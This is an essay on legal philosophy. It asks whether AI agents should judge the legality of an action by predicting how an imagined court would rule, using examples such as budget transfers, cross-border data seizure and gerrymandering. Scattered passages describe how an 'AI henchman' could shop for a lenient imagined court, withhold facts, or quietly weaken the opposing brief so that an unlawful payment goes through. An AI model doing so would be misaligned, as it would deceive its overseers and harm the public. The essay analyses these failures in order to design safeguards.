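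Suppose the first $30 million that left the disaster-relief account this year paid another agency for tents and trucks. An official now tells an AI agent to move $30 million to a different program, and she plans to move another $30 million next month. The agent can imagine a trial court, the Supreme Court or a specialist tribunal hearing the case.

Suppose, as before, that an appeals court has read a similar limit as applying to each transfer separately. A trial judge below that court would have to allow both payments, even if she thought the reading was wrong.

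The Supreme Court would probably apply the limit to the year's total, count the $30 million that has already gone, and forbid both.

The specialist judges, who hear budget disputes all year, might agree with the Supreme Court about the total but regard the tents and trucks as a purchase, not a transfer. The total would then still be zero. This month's payment would bring it to $30 million, which is allowed, but next month's would bring it to $60 million, which isn't.

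| Imagined court | This month's $30 million | Next month's $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court bound by the appeals court | Lawful | Lawful |
| Supreme Court | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Specialist tribunal | Lawful | Unlawful |

The Supreme Court is the strongest candidate, because its reading would settle the matter for every agency. *Erie* predictions and the American accounting rule both use the highest court for much the same reason. But it is also the court most free to overrule precedents, so a designer who picks it has to decide how to handle predicted overrulings. Its justices also hear few budget disputes, and the specialists may know more about what counts as a transfer.

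Picking a trial court is also a problem because an imaginary plaintiff has no address. Someone who sues a federal agency can usually choose among several districts, including the one where she lives. The payment is lawful if she lives under the appeals court that applies the limit to each transfer separately, but it may not be if she lives elsewhere, so an agent that could choose her address could get the ruling it wanted.

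### When two countries' courts disagree

Now suppose the agency suspects that a woman who has moved to Munich is claiming the same relief twice. It tells its agent to copy her bank records from a German server, using a password she once gave the agency. American courts, let's say, would allow this, and German courts would call it a crime. Courts in both countries are competent to hear the case, and each would be confident in its ruling.

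Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law an AI system might follow, including where it operates and where its servers, its developer, deployer or user, and the people its actions affect are located. In this example the agent runs in Virginia, on a model from California, for an agency in Washington, so nearly everything on the list points to an American court. The exception is the location of the affected person, who is in Germany and has the most to lose. The agency could also change some of the other locations by moving its servers.

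Conflict-of-laws rules determine whose law governs a dispute that crosses a border. Each country's courts have their own version of these rules, so the agent can't use them to choose a court without first assuming one.

Kolt and colleagues also ask who has the authority to choose the court: legislators, courts, developers or users. The user is a poor candidate, because an official who can pick the imagined court will be tempted to pick a lenient one, and she can do so without filing a suit there. Companies often choose which country's law governs their contracts, but that choice mainly covers what they owe each other and doesn't excuse them from criminal law. A developer has less interest in any particular payment, but letting it choose would mean that a company in California decides how far German law restrains the American government. Congress has a better claim to choose for American agencies,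 although the woman in Munich may reasonably feel that Congress isn't neutral either.

The agent could refuse to act whenever either country's courts would rule against the action. That works for the bank records, because no court requires the agency to copy them. It fails if an American court orders a disclosure that German law forbids, because refusing would also be illegal. It also gives a veto to any government that makes it a crime to criticize its leaders. So somebody has to decide which countries' courts count, and imagining how a court would rule doesn't help with that decision.

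The best-interpretation standard needs the same list, because German and American statutes are different legal materials. The court-prediction standard doesn't need one, because the agent only has to consider courts that might actually rule on what it does. But an AI henchman would also choose which courts to consider this way.

### Judges drawn at random

Even within one country, the ruling can depend heavily on which judge hears the case. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using random panels of judges to keep one judge's philosophy from spreading to every law-following agent. They expect that pressure on judges to shape agents' behavior will grow as agents do more important work.

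The judges would come from district courts around the country. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the panel to a procedure Congress set up for certain election cases, in which three judges hear the case together because it is especially important that the public accept the result.

The proposal is for real disputes, but a designer could use the same panel as her imagined court. It would then not matter where the imaginary plaintiff lived, since the judges could come from anywhere. An eccentric judge would also need to persuade at least one colleague.

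How much a three-judge panel helps depends on how divided the judges are. If a share *p* of district judges would rule against the transfer, and three of them vote independently, a majority rules against it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When 90% of judges would rule against the transfer, the panel does so about 97% of the time. When 60% would, the panel does so only about 65% of the time, barely better than the 60% for a single judge drawn at random.

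Real courts assign judges by lottery because hundreds of judges can't sit on the same case and nobody should be able to pick the panel. An imagined court doesn't need a lottery, because an agent can estimate what most district judges would do. Imagining three particular judges would only make the answer depend more on chance.

A random panel also leaves several problems unsolved. District judges ordinarily follow the precedents of the appeals court for their own region, so judges from Ohio, Texas and Maine would follow three different sets, and the designer would still have to say which one applies. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most judges share. O'Keefe and colleagues want the panel to decide only in the first instance, which leaves room for a higher court to correct it, but nobody can appeal an imagined panel's ruling. It is also hard to see why the public would accept a ruling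 that three judges never made. And a real panel would dismiss the spending case for lack of standing, just as a single judge would.

### Suspending part of the law

To find out what the spending statute requires, the designer has to suspend the rules on standing. This is awkward for counterfactual adjudication because those rules are also law, and a perfectly law-abiding court would apply them.

If the designer imagined judges who ignore the rules on standing, she would be relying on judges who break the law to say whether the agency is breaking it, which would be odd. It seems better to imagine a legal system in which those rules don't apply, but such a system might differ from ours in other ways. If any taxpayer could sue over transfers, courts would probably have decided dozens of cases about limits like this one, and Congress, expecting lawsuits, might have written the limit more carefully.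 The designer presumably wants to keep today's statute and precedents and add only this one lawsuit.

This is fairly easy to imagine in the spending case. The taxpayer in *Richardson* lost because he had no injury of his own, and whether a plaintiff has an injury does not affect whether "transfer exceeding $50 million in a fiscal year" refers to the year's total. We can therefore suspend the standing rules without changing what the limit means.

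Imagining a ruling is much harder when judges stay out of a dispute for reasons that would also affect their answer. Lack of expertise is one such reason. *Judicially Manageable Standards and Constitutional Meaning*, by Fallon, cites several decisions in which courts refused to rule on the fighting in Southeast Asia. In *DaCosta v. Laird* (1973), a federal appeals court said that judges "deficient in military knowledge" and thousands of miles from the battlefield could not determine whether an operation had escalated the war or was only a new tactic. Those judges would know no more about war if they had the power to decide. They would have to guess or take the generals' word for it, and in the second case an AI agent might as well consult the generals directly instead of imagining a court.

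A different difficulty arises when courts decline a case out of respect for another branch of government, because their reason for declining can also bear on whether the act was legal. The Constitution gives the Senate "the sole Power to try all Impeachments". In *Nixon v. United States* (1993), a federal judge whom the Senate had removed from office argued that he hadn't been given a trial, because a committee, not the full Senate, had heard the witnesses. The Supreme Court refused to decide, partly because it saw no workable standard for what counts as trying someone, and partly because it feared the chaos that judicial review could cause if a president were impeached. The word "sole" is a reason for courts to stay out, but it is also a reason to think that the Senate may decide for itself what a trial involves. If the designer removes the word so that the imagined court can hear the case,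 that also changes the law the court applies.

### Norms that reach further than courts enforce them

Judges' doubts about their own abilities also affect the cases they do hear. In *Fair Measure*, Sager (1978) argued that courts do not enforce some constitutional norms to their "full conceptual limits". Judges may hold back because they doubt that federal courts can write workable standards for state governments and enforce them. Sager thought such doubts had led courts to apply equal protection cautiously to state taxes and regulations. In his view, this caution limits only the courts, and officials' legal obligations "remain in full force" even where judges decline to enforce a norm fully.

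Fallon builds on this argument and gives an example from prisons. Suppose an official punishes an inmate for an offense that she knows he didn't commit. She has plainly denied him due process. But when the inmate sues, the court generally asks only whether "some evidence" supports the punishment, and the official may be able to point to some. This rule is easy for judges to apply and spares them from retrying every disciplinary case. An AI agent that ran the prison's disciplinary system and asked how a court would rule could punish an inmate it knew was innocent.

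No rule on standing or immunity blocks the case here, so there is none to suspend. The court hears the case, but its ruling is still a poor guide to what the official was allowed to do. Sager pointed out that the same institutional worries sometimes lead judges to call an issue a political question and sometimes to reject a claim that deserved more.

Courts can also forbid more than the underlying norm does. The best-known possible example is the rule that police must warn suspects in custody of their rights before questioning them. Henry Monaghan, a law professor, argued in 1975 that judges had created this rule to protect a constitutional value and hadn't found it in the Constitution. The Supreme Court has since called it a constitutional rule. An agent that copies the courts would follow such rules too, which is probably harmless.

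Some scholars reject the idea of a gap between constitutional rights and what courts enforce. Daryl Levinson argued in 1999 that judges don't start with an ideal right and then work out how much of it to enforce. If he is right, officials may have no constitutional duties beyond those that courts enforce.

Judges sometimes talk in ways that are hard to reconcile with this. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), voters claimed that Pennsylvania's legislature had drawn the state's congressional districts to favor one party, which is called a partisan gerrymander. Justice Scalia, writing for four justices, assumed that too much politics in drawing districts is unlawful. He said the issue was "whether it is for courts to say when a violation has occurred" and concluded that it wasn't. This suggests that Scalia saw a gap between what is unlawful and what courts may decide. It doesn't refute Levinson,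 because judges can talk about violations they won't remedy without having a clear idea of what the violations are.

If a competent court exists, an official who wants to obey the Constitution still shouldn't simply copy the courts. Tushnet (1992), in *The Constitution Outside the Courts*, observed that lawyers who concentrate on judicial review "almost naturally" tell other officials to do what judges do. He mentioned asking what courts would say if they faced the issue, but thought there was "a much richer terrain to explore".

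### Dismissing, deferring and deciding

The designer therefore has to decide how much of real courts' restraint her imagined court should keep. Suppose the agency's lawyers have written a competent memo arguing that the limit applies to each transfer separately, and an ordinary transfer has already moved $30 million out of the account.

A court that keeps all of this restraint dismisses the case, and the agent learns nothing about the limit.

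A court that hears the case but defers to the agency asks only whether the memo's reading is reasonable. It might well say yes, since the wording leaves room for argument, and the agent would then make the transfer. But the agency wrote the memo, so it would in effect have approved its own payment. Such deference would also be out of date in an ordinary spending dispute, since the Supreme Court told federal judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies merely because a statute is ambiguous. Deference is still common in cases about prisons and the military.

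A court that decides for itself reads the statute, finds the challenger's argument better and rules against the transfer. Sager's argument favors this court, at least where real judges defer because of their own limitations. If judges approve a punishment because they can't easily find out what happened in a prison, an agent that knows what happened has no reason to approve it.

But a court that never defers can go badly wrong. In principle, Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power to an agency. Fallon reported in 2006 that the Supreme Court had not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935, and that commentators almost unanimously agreed that the rule was essentially unenforced. If an agent imagined a court that enforced the rule to the limit, it might conclude that half of its agency's regulations were void and stop carrying them out. Predicting how a court would rule was supposed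 to prevent unorthodox conclusions like this one.

Sometimes the law requires deference. If a statute lets a department secretary move money whenever *she* judges there is an emergency, a court that relied on its own opinion about emergencies would condemn lawful transfers. So the designer should drop only the deference that comes from the courts' own weaknesses.

Real opinions mix views about what the law requires with doubts about what judges can assess. In *Rostker v. Goldberg* (1981), the Supreme Court said that judicial deference is at its height in challenges to military regulations. According to Fallon, this relaxed review partly reflects a belief that the Constitution sets different standards for military life, and partly a doubt that judges can foresee how their rulings will affect discipline. To remove only the judges' doubts, an agent would have to work out how much of the deference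 they explain, which even the justices may not know.

### Lifting only the bar

Defenders of counterfactual adjudication have a good reply to much of this, which is that the designer should change only the rule that makes the court dismiss the case. Everything else stays the same, including the statutes, the precedents, the judges' knowledge and any deference they would normally show. Similarly, an investigator who asks whether a car with working brakes would have stopped in time assumes the same driver.

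The reply keeps any flaws in real courts' deference, so it doesn't help the inmate. But it keeps the imagined court recognizable, and it often works for immunity. American judges already do something like this. When somebody sues an official for violating the Constitution, the official usually owes no damages unless earlier cases had clearly established the right. Judges may first decide whether she violated the Constitution, then whether she is immune, and they sometimes find both. The usual reasons for immunity, such as the worry that fear of lawsuits makes officials timid, have no bearing on whether she broke the law.

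Presidential immunity is less straightforward. In *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court reasoned partly that Congress can't make it a crime for a president to use powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone. That reasoning limits what the criminal law covers, not just whom prosecutors may charge. If commanding the military is one of these powers, a court might still hold that the murder statute doesn't cover the president's order to kill her opponent, even with the immunity lifted and everything else unchanged.

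The court would have no such trouble with the killing itself, because the team that hacks the campaign bus doesn't hold the president's powers. So the AI agents should ask whether *they* could lawfully drive the bus off the bridge, not whether the president may give the order.

Imagining a ruling also gives reasonable answers to some political questions. If the court in *Nixon* had to decide the merits and nothing else changed, it would still take the word "sole" seriously and would probably let the Senate use a committee. But it could rule against something outrageous. Justice Souter suggested in a separate opinion that courts might step in if the Senate convicted somebody on a coin toss.

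The reply does not work for gerrymandering. Suppose a state legislature tells its AI agent to draw the most lopsided congressional map it can. The four justices in *Vieth* refused to hear such cases mainly because they could find no workable test for when a map is *too* partisan, and a majority of the Supreme Court adopted their position in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). They also worried about the partisan anger these cases would bring on the courts. An imagined court would not face that anger, but if everything else stays the same, it still has no workable test.

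The dissenting justices in *Vieth* proposed three:

- Justice Stevens would have asked whether partisan aims had dominated the drawing of the lines, to the exclusion of every neutral principle.
- Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, set out five things that a challenger would have to show, including an alternative map that did less harm to her party.
- Justice Breyer looked for unjustified entrenchment, such as a party with only minority support managing to take power and hold on to it.

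Giving the imagined court any of these tests would add law that the real court has refused to adopt. Without a test, the imagined court would presumably rule for the state, because the challengers couldn't show that the map broke any rule the court could apply. The agent would then draw the map, even though the justices who refused to hear such cases assumed some maps like it are unlawful.

A court that lacks a workable test may later find one. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Supreme Court abandoned a test for when Congress interferes too much with state governments, because the test had proved unworkable. It suggested that general limits on such interference wouldn't work, and ruled for Congress on the merits. By 1997 it had found two narrower limits that it could enforce. Congress may not force states to pass laws or force state officials to carry out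 federal ones. An agent that imagined how the Court would rule in 1985 would probably have missed both limits.

A designer could tell the agent to refuse whenever the map would fail all three of the dissenters' tests. That might be a sensible precaution, but it would be the designer's own rule, because the Supreme Court has never adopted any of those tests.

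## Which judges, hearing what evidence

After the designer gives her imagined court the power to hear the spending case, she has to choose its judges and decide what evidence they will consider.

### Four kinds of judge

The designer might mean a real judge drawn at random, with whatever skill and prejudices that judge has. Or she might mean the *median judge*, one from the middle of the court when its judges are ranked by how inclined they are to condemn the transfer. A *corrected judge* is a real judge without certain named faults, such as disliking one of the parties. An *errorless judge* never makes a legal mistake.

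Suppose seven of the court's twelve judges would find the transfer unlawful. Two of those seven think the limit applies to each transfer separately, and would rule against the agency only because they dislike the official who ordered the payment. A judge drawn at random would probably condemn the transfer, and the median judge certainly would. If the designer corrects for the dislike, seven of the twelve would allow the transfer, and both answers change. The errorless judge would condemn it, assuming the challenger has the better reading of the statute. The correction makes the court fairer but its answer worse, because the two judges' dislike had been cancelling out their misreading.

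An AI agent doesn't need a full theory of law to imagine a judge who takes no bribes and isn't swayed by personal dislike. But to imagine a judge who makes no legal errors, the agent has to know what counts as a legal error, which is most of what it was trying to learn by imagining the court.

Using the median judge as the standard can give conflicting results when a case raises more than one question. If the first $30 million bought tents and trucks, it may not have been a transfer. The new payment is then unlawful only if the limit covers the year's total *and* the first payment was a transfer. Suppose that eight of twelve judges think the limit covers the year's total and eight think the first payment was a transfer, but only four think both. The median judge on each question sides with the challenger, so a designer who asks the questions one at a time concludes that the payment is unlawful.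 But if the judges vote on the outcome, the agency wins 8–4. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox.

### Twelve judges and 220 panels

Suppose all seven judges sincerely read the limit as covering the year's total, and that the case raises no other question. Federal appeals courts normally hear cases in panels of three, and occasionally the whole court rehears one.

Seven of the twelve judges would rule against the transfer, so a single judge drawn at random would do so with probability 7/12, or 58%. Of the 220 possible three-judge panels, 35 include three of those seven judges and 105 include exactly two, so 140 panels, or 64%, would rule against the transfer. The full court would certainly rule against it, by seven votes to five.

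An agency that was actually sued would face a panel, so 64% is the right forecast for a litigant. But the full court can overrule its panels, and its vote doesn't depend on which judges are drawn, so its decision has a better claim to be "how the court would rule". However, replacing one judge could end the full court's certainty. If one of the seven retired and her successor disagreed with her, the court would split 6–6 and have no majority, while the panel's figure would fall only to 50%. Very large courts don't offer even this certainty. The Ninth Circuit, which has 29 judgeships, normally rehears cases before eleven judges, ten of them drawn by lot.

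All of these figures depend on the assumption that each judge votes the same way regardless of who else is on the panel. But judges persuade one another, and sometimes go along with a colleague to avoid writing a dissent. Engel (2021) points out in *Lucky You* that many courts keep the same judges on a panel, so they learn what to expect from each other. The same three judges might rule differently after five years together than when they first met.

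The judges' politics don't necessarily predict the result either. In *Piercing the Veil of the Panel*, Engel (2026) reports that at the German Constitutional Court, the policy preferences of the party that nominated most of a panel's justices do not significantly explain outcomes. He doesn't treat this as conclusive, because a panel's joint ruling doesn't show how each justice voted.

### What the court would do and what it might do

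Nobody has drawn a panel of judges for the spending case, and nobody will. The test depends on how the court *would* rule, but there may be no fact about that, only about how it *might* rule.

The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the best-known theory of such statements around 1970, and they disagreed about situations like this one. Both used possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that, on their approach, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in all the closest worlds where A happens. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. For example, a dry match would have lit if somebody had struck it, because the room still contains oxygen in the most similar worlds where somebody strikes it.

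Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest, but Stalnaker didn't. The philosopher Rieger quotes W.V. Quine's example of the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? A world where both are Italian seems as close to ours as a world where both are French. Lewis would say both answers are false, because either might have happened. Stalnaker would say one of them is true, but nothing settles which.

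The 220 panels tie in the same way, because a world in which the court's clerk draws one set of three judges is no closer to ours than a world in which she draws another. On Lewis's account, it is false that the court would rule against the transfer, because 80 panels wouldn't, and also false that it would rule for the agency. On Stalnaker's account, one of these statements is true, but nothing determines which, so the agent still has no instruction.

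Lewis's view also has an odd effect on counterfactual adjudication, which counts an action as lawful unless the court would rule against it. Suppose ten of the twelve judges would condemn the transfer. Ten of the 220 possible panels include both of the other judges and would rule for the agency. On Lewis's view, it is then false that the court *would* condemn the transfer, so the transfer counts as lawful even though 95% of panels would condemn it.

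Seating the full court removes the randomness of drawing a panel, but the same judge may also vote differently on different days. In the earlier example, seven judges would usually vote against the transfer and five for it. If each has an independent 10% chance of voting against her usual view, the chance that at least seven vote against the transfer is about 64%, which happens to match the figure for a panel. There is also a 26% chance of a tie.

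The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses Alan Hájek, who pushes this kind of argument much further. Under quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that all the air in an office will end up outside it. Hájek infers that the statement "if a person went into the office, they would breathe normally" is false, as are most ordinary statements of this kind. Karen Lewis replies that in most conversations such possibilities are irrelevant and we leave them out. A designer can likewise ignore the chance that a judge faints on the bench, but five judges out of twelve are too many to treat as a remote possibility.

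### When a probability is enough

A defender of the imagined court can reply that the agent doesn't need to know which way the court would rule, because it can act on a probability. This seems reasonable. If a fair coin is never flipped, most people will still say there is a 50% chance that it would have landed heads. Even a follower of Lewis can agree by slightly rewording the claim: if the clerk drew a panel, there *would be* a 64% chance of a ruling against the transfer. That is true in all of the closest worlds, so the agent has a fact to estimate.

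The agent then needs a threshold for how likely an adverse ruling must be before it refuses. If it refuses whenever an adverse ruling is more likely than not, it refuses the transfer whether the designer has chosen a single judge or a panel. If the threshold is 60%, it refuses under a panel but goes ahead under a single judge, so the designer has to choose the bench and the threshold together.

A sensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *B* be the harm of making an unlawful transfer, *R* the harm of refusing a lawful one, and *p* the chance of an adverse ruling. The expected harm is *pB* if the agent makes the transfer and (1 − *p*)*R* if it refuses, so refusing is better when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *B*). If an unlawful transfer is four times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the agent should refuse when *p* is above 20%. If the payment buys food for flood victims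 and a mistaken refusal is four times as bad as an unlawful transfer, the threshold rises to 80%.

These harms fall on the public and the chance of getting caught is not counted, so this calculation differs from an AI henchman's, though the two may look alike. The official who wants the money moved should not set *B* and *R*.

Another problem with any threshold below certainty is that two statements can each pass it while their combination fails. Philosophers have noticed this in theories that count a "would" statement as true when it is probable enough. Suppose a payment must satisfy four conditions, and the agent approves a condition when the court is at least 90% likely to find it satisfied. If the findings are independent and each is exactly 90% likely, the chance that the court finds all four conditions satisfied is only 66%. The agent should therefore apply its threshold to the ruling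 on the whole payment.

The agent also can't quite determine from a probability whether the transfer is unlawful. A tax lawyer who is 64% confident of winning is usually estimating what a real court will decide, or what the law already says. For the panel's 64%, there is no hidden ruling to estimate. The designer can say that 64% makes the transfer unlawful by definition, but then changing a software setting would change what is legal. It seems better to admit that this test leaves the transfer's legality unsettled, and to have the agent refuse as a precaution.

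### What moves real judges besides the law

A designer who wants a corrected judge has to know which faults to correct. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned what the defendant was like.

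*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges from seven countries, including the American judges already tested. The central legal question was what counts as aiding and abetting war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Each judge received briefs, agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one precedent. The defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful Serbian nationalist, a difference that was legally irrelevant to his guilt.

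| Comparison | Difference in share of convictions upheld | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent for conviction, against weak precedent for the defendant | 5 points | 0.19 |
| Precedent for conviction, against strong precedent for the defendant | 6 points | 0.16 |
| Unsympathetic defendant, against sympathetic defendant | 9 points | 0.06 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of these results meets that standard. An irrelevant number in the instructions had a clearer effect. The instructions explained the sentencing task with an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a higher number tended to give longer sentences (p < 0.01).

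These results don't show that judges ignore precedent. Compared with the strong precedent for the defendant, the precedent for conviction could plausibly have multiplied the odds of upholding the conviction by anywhere from 0.7 to 4, and 4 would be a large effect. Chinese judges, analyzed separately, did respond to precedent. The legal question was also hard. One panel of the real tribunal had reversed the real defendant's conviction, and another had rejected the first panel's reasoning at length. Spamann and colleagues acknowledge that courts follow clear rulings, and point out that every American court has respected the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. So the payments agent can be confident about how judges would treat a $5 billion transfer, but less confident that the statute and precedents alone would decide a closer case.

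The sympathy effect may not carry over to other cases. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They varied which law applied, whether it was a rule or a looser standard, and which party deserved sympathy. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered and at best weak evidence that the law did. An earlier version (Klerman and Spamann 2021) reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. If judges can be free of sympathy and still not follow the law closely, correcting an imagined judge for sympathy won't be enough to make her rule as the law requires.

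Legal experience doesn't obviously help either. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* The judges' decisions followed sympathy, while the students' followed the law, though the sample of judges was small. A larger study, summarized in Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers*, found that 253 judges were better than members of the public or law students at setting aside their political leanings. Judges may be better at ignoring politics than at ignoring whether they like someone.

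Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* describes a study of real courts in which sentences were on average 26 days longer for each crime story on the previous evening's news, and 40 days shorter after reports of judicial errors. Another study, of five million French rulings, found that judges were more lenient on a defendant's birthday. A designer can safely add these influences to her list of faults.

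Other influences are harder to classify. Almost half of US federal judges once attended a controversial two-week course in economics. According to a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does law and economics matter?* (2018), they ruled against regulatory agencies more often afterwards and gave longer criminal sentences. A designer should remove the course's influence from her judge if it taught a political outlook, but removing it would make the judge worse if the course taught something true about how agencies behave. Economists and lawyers disagree about which it taught, and no experiment on judges can settle the question.

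### Three sets of facts

The designer has to choose the judges and also decide what they know. Suppose the agency's ledger records the first $30 million as a purchase of tents. The agent has also read an email in which the official tells the agency's lawyer that nobody bought any tents and that the money went to another program. The email is legally privileged, and a challenger could find no other evidence of what it reveals. Yesterday the bank rejected the payment and returned the money, but nobody at the agency knows this.

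| Record | The first $30 million | Total transferred after the new payment | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows | A disguised transfer | $60 million | Unlawful |
| What a party could prove | A purchase of tents | $30 million | Lawful |
| The full truth | Back in the account | $30 million | Lawful |

The full truth is the natural standard for judging afterwards whether the agency broke the limit. It can't guide the agent directly, because the agent doesn't have it. But a designer who cares about the truth can require simple checks, such as a message to the bank, which would have been enough here. Some laws also depend on what a person knew or intended, and for those laws the full truth includes what the agent or the official knew.

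A court limited to provable facts is closer to a real one, but it rewards people who leave no record. If the official had phoned her lawyer instead of writing, the payment would count as lawful even if the agent had overheard the call. No one would have to destroy a document or commit perjury. The imagined court might also forbid a legal payment because the only person who could confirm that Congress had approved an exception has died.

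Using only what the agent knows avoids both problems, but it rewards ignorance. An official could keep the agent out of her email and then give it a misleading ledger. The best compromise is probably to use what the agent knows plus what it would learn from reasonable checks, with more checking for larger payments.

### Burdens of proof and excluded evidence

Real courts rule without being certain of the facts. In most American civil cases, a party has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true, while prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A civil court can therefore find an act unlawful even when a criminal court finds it unproven. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of two murders in 1995, and two years later a civil jury held him liable for the deaths.

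Rules about which evidence a court may hear can have the same effect. In *United States v. Janis* (1976), Los Angeles police had seized a suspected bookmaker's records under a defective warrant. The criminal court excluded the records, but the Supreme Court let the federal government use them in a civil dispute over his taxes.

An acquittal doesn't show that the defendant's conduct was lawful, so an agent that treated a predicted acquittal as permission could do anything that left room for reasonable doubt.

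Burdens of proof also distort the probability an agent gets by imagining a court. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the first payment was a transfer. If it was, a panel has a 64% chance of ruling against the new payment, and if it wasn't, the new payment is lawful. A civil court would treat the transfer as established, so the chance of an adverse ruling is 64%. A criminal court would treat it as unproven, so the chance of a conviction is zero. The agent's own estimate has to include both uncertainties, which gives 70% × 64%, or 45%. If the agent refuses payments that are more likely than not to be ruled unlawful, it would refuse this one when imagining a civil court but make the payment when using its own estimate.

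Courts need burdens of proof because they have to reach a verdict even when they are unsure, and the criminal burden is high because convicting an innocent person is so bad. A payments agent doesn't convict anyone, and it can often wait a day and ask. It therefore makes sense to remove the burdens, keep the 70% as it is, and set the threshold according to how bad each mistake would be. This is another idealization, because no real court decides cases that way. The designer should keep a burden that belongs to the law governing the payment itself, such as a statute that allows emergency transfers only on clear evidence of an emergency.

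She can treat excluded evidence similarly. Privilege protects conversations with lawyers, and the rule against illegally seized evidence discourages illegal searches. Neither reason bears on whether the agency bought tents, so the imagined court should read the email. The hearsay rule is different. Courts exclude secondhand statements partly because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker, which is a reason to doubt the statement, so the agent should give it less weight even if it doesn't exclude it. Using privileged messages also has a drawback, because officials may stop being frank with their lawyers if an agent can refuse payments over what they write. An agency could reasonably decide to keep its agents out of that correspondence.

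### One agent speaking for everyone

When an AI agent imagines a court hearing, it may supply the facts, write both briefs and then decide how the judges would assess them. Unlike the parties in a real court, it then has no opponent looking for what it left out.

An incomplete account of the facts can mislead even excellent judges. Suppose the agency has a panel of retired judges who answer legal questions before money is transferred. The agent asks whether it may transfer $30 million under a limit of $50 million a year, but doesn't mention that $30 million has already been transferred that year. The judges say yes, which is correct on the facts they were given. More legal skill wouldn't have revealed the earlier transfer, which they could have found in the ledger.

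If the agent supplies the facts honestly but writes the arguments for both sides, retired judges can fill some gaps from their own knowledge of the law, but imagined judges have only the agent's knowledge. Suppose a lawyer or an agent has a 20% chance of overlooking the decisive precedent. Two lawyers working independently would both overlook it only 4% of the time, but an agent arguing both sides would overlook it 20% of the time. A second copy of the same model would help less than a second lawyer, since the copies would tend to miss the same things. An agent inclined to carry out its instructions could also write a slightly weaker brief for the challenger without including anything false.

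Real judges sometimes hear only one side too, for instance when the police apply for a search warrant. American ethics rules then require a lawyer to disclose every material fact she knows, including those that hurt her case, but judges don't always get the full picture. The court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents in the United States usually hears only from the government. Its judges approved four FBI applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found seventeen significant errors or omissions in those applications.

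In 2015, Congress had given that court a way to appoint outside lawyers to present other arguments in important cases. A designer could similarly have a separate system, preferably from a different developer, argue for the challenger. That system would need its own access to the ledger and the bank, because an advocate who sees only the payments agent's summary can't find what it omits.

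## Does the imagined court collapse into the best reading of the law?

An agent that imagines an errorless judge has to interpret the statute to know how she would rule. Critics can therefore object that counterfactual adjudication collapses into the best-interpretation standard when its judges make no errors.

### The argument in six steps

1. Under counterfactual adjudication, an action is unlawful if and only if the imagined court would rule it unlawful.
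2. Either the imagined judges can make mistakes about the law or they can't.
3. If they can, they may rule against an action that the law allows, or allow one that it forbids, and the standard then counts their mistake as the law.
4. If they can't, they rule against an action exactly when the law forbids it.
5. An agent can then predict their ruling only by first working out what the law forbids.
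6. So the standard either gets some of the law wrong or adds nothing to the best-interpretation standard.

Step 3 relies on the idea that judges can get the law wrong. Someone who thinks the law is whatever judges decide will reject it, but most people who argue about court decisions take it for granted. Cox (2023), a law professor, assumes it makes sense to say a judge should have decided a case differently. Defenders of the imagined court can't easily deny that judges can get the law wrong. They keep bribed judges off the court because a bribe can produce the wrong ruling, and a ruling can be wrong only if something other than the ruling itself makes it wrong.

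Step 5 assumes that the agent has no other way to find out how errorless judges would rule. No such judge exists, so the agent has no decisions to study. If one sat in Ohio and published her decisions, the agent could look them up, or find patterns in them, without understanding the statute.

### What "collapse" can mean

The charge bundles together three claims, and each could be true without the others:

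- *Same verdicts.* The two standards call the same actions unlawful.
- *Law first.* The court would rule against an action because the law forbids it. It is not that the law forbids the action because the court would rule against it.
- *Same reasoning.* An AI agent would go through the same steps whichever standard it used.

Even if imagined rulings always matched the law (*same verdicts*), it wouldn't follow that the law determines the rulings (*law first*), because the rulings could instead determine the law. The reading on a good kitchen scale always matches the weight of the flour because the weight causes the reading, whereas the winning bid at an auction always matches the sale price because the bid sets the price.

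Even if the law is the main reason courts rule as they do, their verdicts can differ from the best reading of it, because a muddled precedent or a tired judge may sometimes lead them to rule wrongly. The two are guaranteed to match only if the law fully explains how courts rule.

*Law first* also does not establish *same reasoning*. The moon's gravity explains the tides, but a fisherman can predict them from last week's tides without knowing any physics. Similarly, an agent could predict how real judges will rule from their past votes, without interpreting the law.

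*Same reasoning* guarantees that the agent gives the same answers under both standards, but not that those answers are right under both. An agent that assumes every competent judge would accept its argument gives the same answers under both, even if competent judges would reject that argument.

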